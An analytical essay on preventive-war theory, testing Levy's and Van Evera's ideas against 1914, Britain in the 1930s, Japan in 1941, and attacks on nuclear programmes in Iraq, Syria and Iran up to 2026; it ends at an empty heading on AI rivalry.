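The bargaining models explain why leaders who expect decline might choose to fight, but not how often real leaders do. Van Evera tried to find out in *Causes of War* (1999). He hypothesizes that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply, and he calls the periods these fluctuations create "windows". A single shift in power gives the declining state a window of opportunity while it is still ahead and a window of vulnerability after it has fallen behind.

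Van Evera thinks windows can cause war even if nobody sets out to start one. A declining state may launch a preventive attack, but it may also rush to settle disputes while it is still strong, and make diplomatic mistakes. Or it may give up on diplomacy because it expects the rising state to break agreements later. The unsettled disputes can then lead to war years afterwards. Windows also give states a reason to hide their grievances, which makes it harder to work out what concessions would satisfy them. Once the shift in power is over, the two states often clash over privileges that the declining state still holds.

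Levy's preventive motivation covers only some of the wars that Van Evera's theory covers. If a risen state starts a war over privileges, that supports Van Evera's theory but not Levy's.

A rising state should want to avoid war until it is stronger, which ought to make peace easier. Van Evera agrees but thinks this only partly offsets the danger of war, because the declining state has little reason to trust an agreement.

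He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably stemmed from windows, including windows that leaders only imagined. He thinks real windows are rare and seldom large, but that governments often exaggerate them. If he is right, researchers who compare wars with measured changes in power may find only a weak connection, even if fear of decline has caused many wars.

### Is a military advantage enough?

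In *Windows of Opportunity*, Lebow (1984) asked whether states go to war because they have a window of opportunity. At the time, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most US land-based missiles in a first strike, and that Soviet leaders might then attack. Lebow doubted that a military advantage would by itself lead a state to attack.

Lebow's comparison of cases relied more on present advantage than on fear of losing it, so Levy thought it might be more informative about static balances of power than about power shifts.

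Germany's behavior before the First World War suggests that states don't always attack when their advantage is greatest. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany probably had a better chance of winning a European war then than at any time in the next decade, but it did not attack. It went to war in 1914, when Russia was much stronger and German leaders expected it to be stronger still by 1917.

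This is evidence against the simple advantage theory, but it doesn't clearly support Levy's. German leaders in 1905 could have predicted that Russia would recover, in which case they also had a reason to fight before it did. Either they didn't expect the recovery to go so far, or something else held them back.

### Statistical tests

Statistical studies can include the many power shifts that ended peacefully. *Commitment Problems*, a teaching text, describes a typical design in which researchers take every pair of states in each year from 1816 to 2010 and test whether a coming change in their relative power makes a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) between them more likely. With 190 states, there are 17,955 pairs in a single year, nearly all of them at peace.

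This design doesn't record which state in a pair started the dispute. If disputes became more common before power shifts, either Organski's dissatisfied challenger or Levy's frightened declining state could have started them.

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, pointed out that nobody had run a general statistical test of the preventive motive. He defined the motive in measurable terms and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent statistical effect on the probability of war.

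These findings are compatible. Suppose the motive is present in 12 out of 20 wars, and also in 60 per cent of the pairs of states that stay at peace. Because it is equally common in both groups, it doesn't help us predict which pairs will fight. Historians who study only wars could easily find preventive reasoning in most of them and overestimate its importance.

Citing Lemke's study, Levy argues that research of this kind needs several measures of power instead of a single index. The standard data come from the Correlates of War project, whose combined index averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Suppose a state has 5 per cent of the world total on all six, then buys enough modern aircraft to raise its share of military spending to 6 per cent. Its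 score rises only from 5 to about 5.17, even though it may now be able to bomb its neighbour's cities for the first time.

Levy's examples of step-level shifts include the Russian army and railway reforms due by 1917, the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear programme. He thinks the Correlates of War indicators capture none of them adequately. A study that misses the shifts leaders fear most could find no effect even if those shifts often lead to war. But Levy's criticism doesn't show that better data would reveal an effect, and the gradual shifts that these indicators measure well are also part of his theory.

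The preventive motive is also hard to test because it depends on what leaders expect, and researchers usually have data only on what happened. A state that grew quickly may have surprised everyone. A successful preventive war can keep the expected power shift out of the data, because the target never becomes as strong as its enemy feared.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war. They found that as a state's expected chance of winning rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

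This is better evidence for Levy than a link between power shifts and disputes, because it identifies who started the war. It is also a reason to doubt that Lemke's result is conclusive. But the forecast is still only a proxy for what leaders believed. A state with improving prospects might also make more demands and get into more quarrels, and its rivals might attack for that reason.

A power shift could also raise the chance of war and still leave it very low. If a shift doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, almost every declining state would remain at peace.

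### Germany's fear of 1917

The case for preventive motivation in 1914 begins with Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan. In 1913 and 1914 Russia adopted a "Great Programme" to enlarge its peacetime army by nearly 40 per cent by 1917. It was also building railways towards the German border, partly with French loans.

The railways threatened Germany's war plan, which depended on Russia being slow to assemble its army. Most German troops would attack France first, try to defeat it in about six weeks, then move east. If Russia could mobilise much faster, Germany would have to fight two strong armies at once. German generals therefore had a rough date after which their plan might no longer work.

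Moltke's remark that war should come "the sooner the better" dates from a meeting on 8 December 1912, which the kaiser called after hearing that Britain would probably support France in a European war. Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy, wanted to delay any war by about eighteen months so that the navy could finish a submarine harbour and widen the Kiel Canal for its largest ships. Moltke replied that the army's position would get worse in the meantime. So leaders within one government could disagree about whether waiting would help them.

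It seems too strong to treat this meeting as a decision to start a war in 1914, as some historians do. Admiral Georg von Müller, who was there, wrote in his diary that the result was almost nothing. He was disappointed that Moltke hadn't proposed an ultimatum to Russia or France that would start the war while making Germany appear to be in the right. Levy notes that Moltke later came to believe that "the attack must come from the Slavs".

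These statements help explain why Bethmann, the chancellor, insisted in 1914 that Russia mobilise first. He wanted the Social Democrats' votes and was worried about how Britain would react. A government that wanted only to defend itself might also have waited, so the waiting alone is weak evidence of its motive. The earlier statements are stronger evidence because in them German leaders discussed how to make a war they might choose look defensive.

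Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later wrote that Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. Jagow says he refused to help bring about such a war. He had a reputation to protect when he wrote this, but his account fits what Moltke said in 1912.

We can't infer what the whole government wanted from Moltke's views. In an article from the winter of 1990–91, Levy argued that German leaders' first choice was a war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, followed by a continental war against Russia and France, then a negotiated settlement, and last a war that included Britain. The preventive motive can explain why they ranked a continental war above a settlement, but not why they most wanted a Balkan war that would have left the Russian army intact, although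 a victory there would have strengthened Germany's ally.

The last days of July fit this ranking fairly well. On 29 July Britain warned Germany that it might not stay out of the war. According to Van Evera, Bethmann and the kaiser then tried to restrain Austria-Hungary, but Bethmann gave up late on 30 July after the General Staff reported Russian military preparations. He explained that these "compel speedy decision if we do not wish to expose ourselves to surprises", which is preemptive reasoning. German leaders may have been willing to risk a war because they feared Russia's future strength, but they seem to have stopped trying to avoid one because they were afraid of falling behind that week.

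### Why 1914 and not earlier?

In *First World War*, Mulligan asks why a general war did not break out much sooner if Europe was so militarised. The great powers had been at peace with one another for 44 years, despite repeated crises.

Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, compared the July Crisis of 1914 with three Balkan crises in 1912 and 1913. They argue that slowly changing social, cultural or structural conditions cannot explain why war came in 1914, because those conditions were much the same in the earlier crises. The argument also applies to the preventive motive. Moltke already wanted war in 1912, so his fear of Russia cannot by itself explain why Germany fought in 1914 rather than earlier.

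Their explanation starts with changes in the Balkans. In the wars of 1912 and 1913, Serbia nearly doubled its territory, mostly at the expense of the Ottoman Empire. A larger Serbia could tie down more Austro-Hungarian troops in a general war, and Germany was relying on those troops to hold off Russia while it attacked France. So a shift in the balance between two smaller armies could worsen Germany's position against Russia, even though the change would not appear in an index of German and Russian power.

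The other major difference was the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. His death removed the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna and gave Austria-Hungary a reason to attack Serbia that other governments could understand. Levy and Mulligan therefore think the assassination was more than a pretext for a war that Vienna or Berlin already wanted, which is how many accounts treat it.

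If the assassination was necessary for the war, the preventive motive was not sufficient, though it may still have been necessary. War would have been much riskier for Austria-Hungary without German support, and Germany might have withheld it if its leaders had expected to be stronger in 1917 than in 1914. Levy and Mulligan treat the changes in power and alliances as the core of the explanation, and the assassination as another critical difference.

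We can't know what would have happened without the assassination in 1914, but another crisis might have come in 1915 or 1916, when German leaders would have been even closer to the date they feared. The assassination may therefore explain the war's timing better than it explains why there was a war.

### Was Germany's fear the main cause?

Some scholars think this debate pays too much attention to Germany. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, recalls that on 2 August 1914 the Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart wrote in the New York Times that Austrian fear of a Serb empire was the real cause of the war. Germany invaded Belgium two days later, and within weeks other explanations had overshadowed Hart's. Williamson describes more recent scholarship as an "erosion of the German paradigm".

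Fear of decline may still be part of the explanation if the emphasis moves to Vienna. Austro-Hungarian leaders worried that a growing Serbia would attract the empire's South Slav population, and that the empire would lose territory and cohesion as a result. This fear only partly resembles Levy's preventive motivation, because Serbia was never going to overtake Austria-Hungary as a military power.

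In *Was the First World War a Preventive War?*, Vasquez (2014) would call the war preventive only if the preventive motivation was its primary cause and any other causes were absent or clearly subordinate. He applies this test to individual German decision-makers, then considers a different explanation based on Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia.

Very few wars could meet this standard. Even if most of the German government had shared Moltke's fear, war would still have required Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia and Russia's decision to support Serbia. Vasquez's test is useful for deciding whether to call the whole war preventive, but a preventive motive that fails it could still have been a major cause. This is one reason Levy prefers to ask what the motive contributed.

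### Why didn't Russia play for time?

If Russia was going to be much stronger by 1917, it had good reason to avoid a war in 1914. Van Evera's theory predicts that rising states will try to lull their rivals. Russia instead supported Serbia and began military preparations.

Levy wanted scholars to ask whether a rising state fears an attack, tries to appease its rival, or even considers striking first. Germany was a rising state at sea before 1914, and its leaders worried that Britain would destroy their growing fleet in harbour, as it had attacked Denmark's at Copenhagen in 1807. They feared this preventive attack while considering a preventive war of their own on land.

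Levy suggested several explanations for Russia's behaviour. Either side might have misjudged the shift in power, the two sides might have been looking at different kinds of power, or domestic politics might have mattered more than strategy.

Russian leaders may no longer have thought that concessions would buy them time. Russia had backed down in 1909, when Germany supported Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. At a ministers' meeting on 24 July 1914, Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, admitted that rearmament was incomplete. But he argued that Russia's caution had failed to placate Germany and Austria-Hungary, and that a firmer policy was best. On this view, giving way over Serbia would only lead to further demands before 1917.

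Giving way would also have offset some of the strength Russia expected to gain by waiting. If Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, it could send more troops against Russia in a later war, and other Balkan states might decide that Russian protection was worthless. Waiting was attractive only if, even after these losses, Russia's position would be better in 1917 than in 1914.

Russia could also expect its relative power to grow on land but shrink at sea, at least until it finished its own battleships. The Ottoman navy was about to receive two modern battleships from British shipyards, and Russia had nothing comparable in the Black Sea. This threatened Russia's position near the Turkish Straits, through which much of its trade passed. Waiting therefore looked less comfortable than a count of soldiers would suggest, though this didn't make war with Germany attractive in 1914.

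Mistakes made the confrontation worse. Russia's leaders didn't know that people within Serbia had a role in the assassination. Van Evera records that on 24 July the German ambassador told Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, that Austria-Hungary had limited aims, but Sazonov didn't believe him. Further assurances on 26 July eased his concerns, but Russia had already begun preliminary mobilisation.

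Sazonov and his civilian colleagues also misunderstood what mobilisation would mean. They thought Russia could mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, and did not learn that this was impossible until an absent general returned on 26 July. When they approved the first measures, they didn't know that German mobilisation would lead directly to war. Russian leaders may therefore have thought they were sending a warning when they were giving Germany a reason to attack.

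Jack Snyder broadened the puzzle in a 2014 article, arguing that all the continental great powers thought 1914 was a better time to fight than later. He called this a paradox, because if delay hurts one side, it should help the other. Levy replied in their 2015 exchange, "Everyone's Favored Year for War – or Not?"

The answer depends partly on what leaders were comparing. Russian leaders may have preferred war in 1914 to abandoning Serbia without preferring it to the same war in 1917. Only the second preference would create Snyder's paradox. Alliances could also have made 1914 look attractive to both sides. France, for example, could be more confident of Russian help in a war that began in the Balkans than in one over a colony, even if Russia would have a better army three years later.

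### Why did Britain and France wait in the 1930s?

Britain and France faced an unusually clear shift in power when Germany rearmed. The Versailles treaty had limited the German army to 100,000 men. Hitler took office in January 1933, reintroduced conscription in March 1935, and sent troops into the Rhineland a year later. Many people have since argued that the Allies should have fought then, before Germany became more dangerous.

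Levy and Norrin Ripsman argue in their 2007 article "The Preventive War that Never Happened" that British leaders expected the shift to be temporary. An early war would have forced Britain to fight before its rearmament had made much progress.

Silverstone gives a different reason for Britain's restraint in 1936. As Levy summarises it, British leaders feared that an attack would leave their security problems unsolved and help create an unstable postwar order that others saw as illegitimate. Britain and France also feared that a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home and undermine national unity. Levy considers the argument important but says it needs more evidence.

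The two explanations are compatible but make different predictions. If Ripsman and Levy are right, clear evidence that Germany would keep its lead should have made British leaders much more willing to attack in 1936. If Silverstone is right, they might still have refused, because a military victory would not have produced a lasting settlement.

Waiting was riskier for Britain than it looked, partly because British rearmament gave Hitler a closing window of his own. In November 1937 he told his senior commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its relative strength would then fall as other countries rearmed. The British were right that Germany's advantage would be temporary, but that gave Hitler a reason to use it while it lasted. He also wanted territory in the east regardless of the balance of power, so the window may have affected when he fought more than whether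 he did.

This case counts against any claim that closing windows usually lead to war. It counts less against Levy's version, which depends on what leaders expect. But if scholars infer from the lack of an attack that leaders weren't afraid, no case could count against the theory. Ripsman and Levy's explanation is therefore useful only if British records from before the decision show that leaders expected Britain to recover.

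### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked a country whose economy was many times larger than its own. In July 1940 the US Congress had approved an enormous expansion of the navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. Then in the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, so Japan would grow weaker even if the new American ships were late.

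Leaders who expect to lose a war later may fight even if their chances now are poor. Japan's leaders considered the alternative, accepting American terms over the war in China, intolerable. The oil embargo shows how pressure meant to restrain a state can close its window faster. Van Evera notes that the attack on Pearl Harbor was a tactical success but a strategic disaster, because it energised the American public for war.

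### How the choice of cases affects the evidence

Van Evera's three case studies of windows are Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. Studies like these can show whether leaders talked about a closing window and behaved as the theory predicts, but we can't tell how often windows lead to war without knowing how many windows there have been. If there were 20 comparable windows since 1756, his nine wars would mean that 45 per cent led to war. If there were 300, the figure would be 3 per cent.

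Even a war that fits the theory might have happened without a window. Van Evera recognises this problem when he discusses first-strike advantages and asks whether the other causes present would have been enough to start the war. Evidence from a case can show that a cause was operating without showing that it affected the outcome.

Studies that count past cases miss some of the most dangerous power shifts. Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* that the threat of attack can stop a state from arming, in which case a researcher has no power shift or war to count. And when a state launches a preventive war against one that wasn't arming, a dataset based on actual weapons would show no shift and might classify the war under another cause.

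Concessions can prevent war in other cases. Kim and Morrow (1992) argue that if states can foresee a shift in power, they should grant a rising state's demands as it grows, so that its grievances don't accumulate and lead to a major war. The shifts that end in war would then be unusual, because they happened too fast, the states misjudged them, or the states couldn't divide what they were arguing about, so we shouldn't assume that an ordinary shift carries the same risk.

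The formal models predict war when a power shift is large and rapid, but researchers may also have trouble finding enough shifts of this kind to study. Monteiro and Debs (2018) say in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts this large and rapid are exceedingly rare. A statistical study of all power shifts will therefore cover mostly slow changes that states could manage with concessions. Lemke found no consistent effect, but there could still be a strong effect in a few extreme cases.

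Even in the German case, how often preventive fear led to war depends on which crises we count. If we count only 1914, it led to war in the one case we have. But German officers had also pressed for war in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912, and their government refused each time. If we include those crises, preventive arguments preceded war in one of four. The four aren't independent tests, because the same government was watching the same rival throughout, and some of its leaders may have been more willing to fight in 1914 because they regretted having waited earlier.

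## Do states strike when a rival nears a nuclear weapon?

States can manage most power shifts with gradual concessions, but a rival's first nuclear weapon suddenly changes the balance of power. Levy treats acquiring one as the clearest example of a threshold that can provoke an attack.

A rival's first nuclear weapon shifts power sharply, because a state that could have invaded the year before must now consider losing a city if it tries. The change also looks permanent, since South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. Intelligence agencies can also estimate roughly when a rival will have a bomb.

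A nuclear programme also gives an attacker a specific target. A weapons programme may depend on one building, whereas bombing can't stop a population from growing. A limited strike is therefore possible where the only other military option would be a full war.

### When is a limited strike worth the risk?

In Levy's account, the case for a limited strike depends on its chance of success, the likely retaliation and the time the rival would need to rebuild. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival's bomb would do a state 10 units of harm a year through lost security and bargaining leverage. An air raid has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the rival's only reactor, which would take five years to replace, and the state expects retaliation to do 25 units of harm. The raid would prevent 40 units of harm on average (80 per cent of five years at 10 a year), which is more than the retaliation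 would cause, so it is worth the risk. If the rival could rebuild in two years, the raid would prevent only 16 units, and the state should hold back.

The delay caused by an attack could be worth more if the rival's government fell or agreed to a deal in the meantime, and less if the attack made the rival try harder to get a bomb.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, officially for peaceful research. Israel was worried about Iraq's programme well before it bombed the reactor. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel approached Iran in 1977 about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites. Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Iranian jets bombed Osirak days later but did little damage. The thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* recounts that Israel also tried diplomatic pressure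 before its air force destroyed the reactor in June 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. Begin was describing a future danger, not an imminent Iraqi attack, so his reasoning was preventive in Levy's sense. The danger was easier to believe in because Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973.

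All of Levy's variables seemed to favour a strike. Iraq had one main facility, it would need a foreign supplier to replace the reactor, and its army was busy fighting Iran.

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor was not yet operating. Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep international inspectors from learning more about the site. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

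Before the attack, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused. He wrote in his memoir that the US Air Force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Both governments thought they could destroy the reactor, so the chance of success doesn't explain their different decisions. Israel was much closer to Syria and had more to fear from a Syrian bomb. Bush may also have found it easier to refuse if he expected Israel to act alone.

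### Why did the United States hold back?

The United States considered attacking three other nuclear programmes and decided against it each time.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb earlier than most American analysts had expected. Before then, the United States had few bombs and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and an attack would probably have started a war in Europe. Some Americans still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union could already retaliate with nuclear weapons.

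In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb. Fuhrmann records that the options included hitting Chinese plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Less than eight years later, President Richard Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations, so an attack would have hit a country that soon became a useful partner against the Soviet Union.

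The North Korean crisis began when the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. North Korea responded to demands for special inspections by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defense secretary in 1994, later said that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the nuclear programme. That year the two governments instead reached a deal called the Agreed Framework.

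| Programme | What would a strike have to destroy? | Likely retaliation | Could the target rebuild alone? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One main reactor | Limited, because Iraq was fighting Iran | Not the same kind of reactor | Israel attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, not yet operating | Uncertain, from a much weaker army | Probably not | Israel attacked |
| Soviet Union, from 1945 | Many sites, some unknown | War in Europe | Yes | The United States held back |
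| China, early 1960s | A small number of plants | War with China | Probably | The United States held back |
| North Korea, 1994 | Mainly one site, Yongbyon | War in Korea, with Seoul in artillery range | Probably | The United States held back and made a deal |

Likely retaliation distinguishes the nuclear programmes that states attacked from those they didn't better than the number of targets does. North Korea wasn't attacked, even though its programme was also concentrated at one site. Fuhrmann says the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe.

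But Israel carried out both attacks in this comparison, and the United States held back in the other three cases. A few nuclear bombs could have destroyed most of Israel, whereas the United States could hope to deter a small nuclear power. We can't tell from five cases how much of the difference came from the targets and how much from the governments deciding whether to attack.

The 1994 deal also shows that an agreement can delay a nuclear programme without force. It froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years, and the country did not test a bomb until 2006. But North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment during the freeze, so an agreement can also lead a state to hide its programme.

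### What predicts an attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. When Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code, they got the same result for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845, almost three times its standard error. That confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the finding would hold with different cases or variables.

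In a later survey, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Many of these attacks took place in wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian heavy-water plant supplying Germany's programme, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr during the Iran–Iraq War, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A state that is already fighting has less to lose by adding a reactor to its targets, and Iraq's raids on Bushehr were part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial sites. Fuhrmann calls only the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007 bolts from the blue.

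Every country without the bomb whose nuclear program was attacked was non-democratic. Fuhrmann suggests that autocrats seem more likely to use nuclear weapons or threaten others with them because they answer to fewer people at home. Another possible reason is that Britain and France, two of the democracies that built the bomb, were allies of the United States. The statistical model includes foreign policy interests, which should help separate these explanations, but there are few cases.

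In a working-paper version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that their results challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This finding may be compatible with the American decisions on China and North Korea, despite the apparent conflict, because the study covered both attacks and cases where states only considered attacking. Kennedy's deliberations therefore count, even though he never ordered a strike. A test that combines the two can show what makes leaders consider an attack, but not what then stops them.

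India's plans against Pakistan show the difference between considering an attack and carrying one out. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation. The expected drawbacks of an attack can therefore matter a great deal when leaders decide whether to strike, even if they don't predict which programmes governments will consider attacking.

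Published counts probably also miss some attacks. Horschig notes in *Turning a Blind Eye* that few countries have openly admitted using force against nuclear programmes, although several such operations have taken place quietly. Her data on preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 show an overall rise.

### Did the Osirak strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the United States and its allies attacked it in 1991. Supporters of Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor can argue that it removed Iraq's quickest route to a bomb, using plutonium from the reactor, and forced Iraq to attempt the slower route of enriching uranium.

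Sceptics reply that the reactor Israel destroyed might never have led to a bomb. They argue that it was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would have had to make the plutonium illegally. If anyone had noticed, Iraq's supplier would probably have cut off the fuel.

The strike also seems to have made Saddam more determined. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was slow and badly run, but she found that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam increased both the scientists and the money committed to the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha tenfold.

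Both sides could be right, because a strike can slow a programme and still make a bomb more likely. Suppose that without the raid Iraq had a 30 per cent chance of seriously trying to build a bomb, and a serious attempt had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. The overall chance of a bomb would be 18 per cent. If the raid made a serious attempt certain but cut its chance of success to 30 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 30 per cent.

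These numbers are invented, and the result depends on what Saddam would have done without the raid. If he would have started a weapons programme anyway, the delay was a clear gain for Israel. He was fighting a long war against a larger neighbour, so he had other reasons to want a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the covert programme was new is evidence that the raid influenced his decision, but he might have made a similar one a year or two later without it.

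Because Iraq kept its nuclear programme secret, American bombers missed some of its facilities in 1991. The United States didn't know that they existed or where they were. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq's programme ended after Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. Israel could not have counted on those events when it bombed Osirak, so the fact that Iraq never built a bomb is weak evidence that the raid succeeded by itself.

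The Syrian case is stronger evidence that strikes can work. Syria is not known to have replaced its reactor, perhaps because it had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years after the strike.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. Years before the attacks, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy. He also warned that Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil.

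Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, saying it aimed to prevent an Iranian nuclear bomb. Iran said its programme was peaceful. After more than a week of fighting, the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A ceasefire ended the conflict on its twelfth day. Sharman and Tanno (2025) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief says Iran could again begin enriching uranium* that the IAEA had seen no programme aimed at nuclear weapons, but that Iran had not answered important questions, including why inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

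Israel's stated reason fits Levy's definition of prevention because it concerned a weapon that Iran might acquire, not an imminent attack.

The other reading is that Israel acted opportunistically. Iran and its allies, particularly the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, were weaker than they had been for years, so Israel could attack with less risk. The attack could still have been preventive if Israeli leaders expected Iran to recover, because their window was then closing. It was not preventive if they would have attacked a weak Iran regardless of what they expected later. The public statements aren't enough to determine which was the case, and the private records that might be are not available.

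Estimates of the damage differed widely. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the programme and set Iran back by decades. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated a delay of months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the damage was severe but not total, and that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) gives the best public estimates of the delay, which come from anonymous sources who described US intelligence assessments to Reuters. Before the June war, analysts thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need about nine months to a year. The attacks therefore added about three to nine months.

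Such an estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. In May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, the estimate was still nine months to a year, and no Iranian bomb had appeared. So the actual delay depends at least as much on whether Iran's leaders choose to build a weapon as on how many machines the attackers destroyed.

The attacks delayed Iran only briefly, mainly because its uranium seems to have survived. The IAEA says Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons, and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In The Korea Herald's *Grossi: Iran's uranium likely still at Isfahan* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi says most of it is probably still in the Isfahan complex. He adds that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant there, which the attacks apparently missed.

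The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Grossi said that before June 2025 his inspectors had a "perfect view" of the number of centrifuges and the amount of material. They then lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer verify where the uranium was. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poorer information about a rival's programme can make preventive war more likely. A strike that destroys equipment but drives out inspectors may therefore give the attacker another reason to strike.

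### Was the war of 2026 preventive?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian envoys were still holding indirect talks. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the region, and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supply.

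American officials gave several explanations for attacking Iran. Vice-President JD Vance said the goal was to ensure Iran could never obtain a nuclear weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" around its nuclear programme. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that he also said the United States had to act before Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated against American forces. Trump said he had thought Iran would attack first.

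Rubio's shield argument is preventive in Levy's sense. If Iran's missiles would soon make an attack on its nuclear sites too dangerous, the United States had a reason to attack while it still could, even if Iran was not working on a bomb at the time.

His other argument is closer to preemption because he expected an attack within days. It is an unusual case, though, because Iran would have been responding to an Israeli attack that the United States could have tried to stop. Trump's claim describes ordinary preemption if he believed it, but Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said he had seen no evidence that Iran was about to strike first.

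The evidence for an urgent nuclear motive is mixed. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* (2026) reports that Grossi had also seen no "major activity" of that kind. American strikes concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry. These targets are consistent with a war meant mainly to weaken or replace the Iranian government, which was also an American aim.

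But leaders could have feared a nuclear-armed Iran without any sign that it was rebuilding. The enriched uranium was still unaccounted for, and the remaining material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach, so the lack of strikes on it doesn't show that leaders were unconcerned. Their public case may also differ from their motive, as with Iraq in 2003. The United States and Israel may have had different motives, as Israel, Britain and France did in 1956. Israel had long regarded Iran's missiles and nuclear programme as threats to its existence, while Warner said the missiles threatened Israel but not the United States.

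In May, after two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. That estimate may understate the war's effect. Rubio has argued that the destruction of Iran's air defences makes it harder for Iran to protect any future attempt to build a bomb, and David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, thinks Israel's killing of Iranian scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. But the war had also cost the US military $48.3 billion by November, according to the Defense Department, and that figure excludes the worldwide rise in fuel prices.

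In late October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had still seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites (Business Standard, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*, 2026). His inspectors still couldn't verify what had happened to the uranium. The next month, Trump said he was inclined to resume the strikes in the new year unless Iran agreed to a deal (JNS, *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached*, 2026).

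## Could a rival's AI progress look like a closing window?

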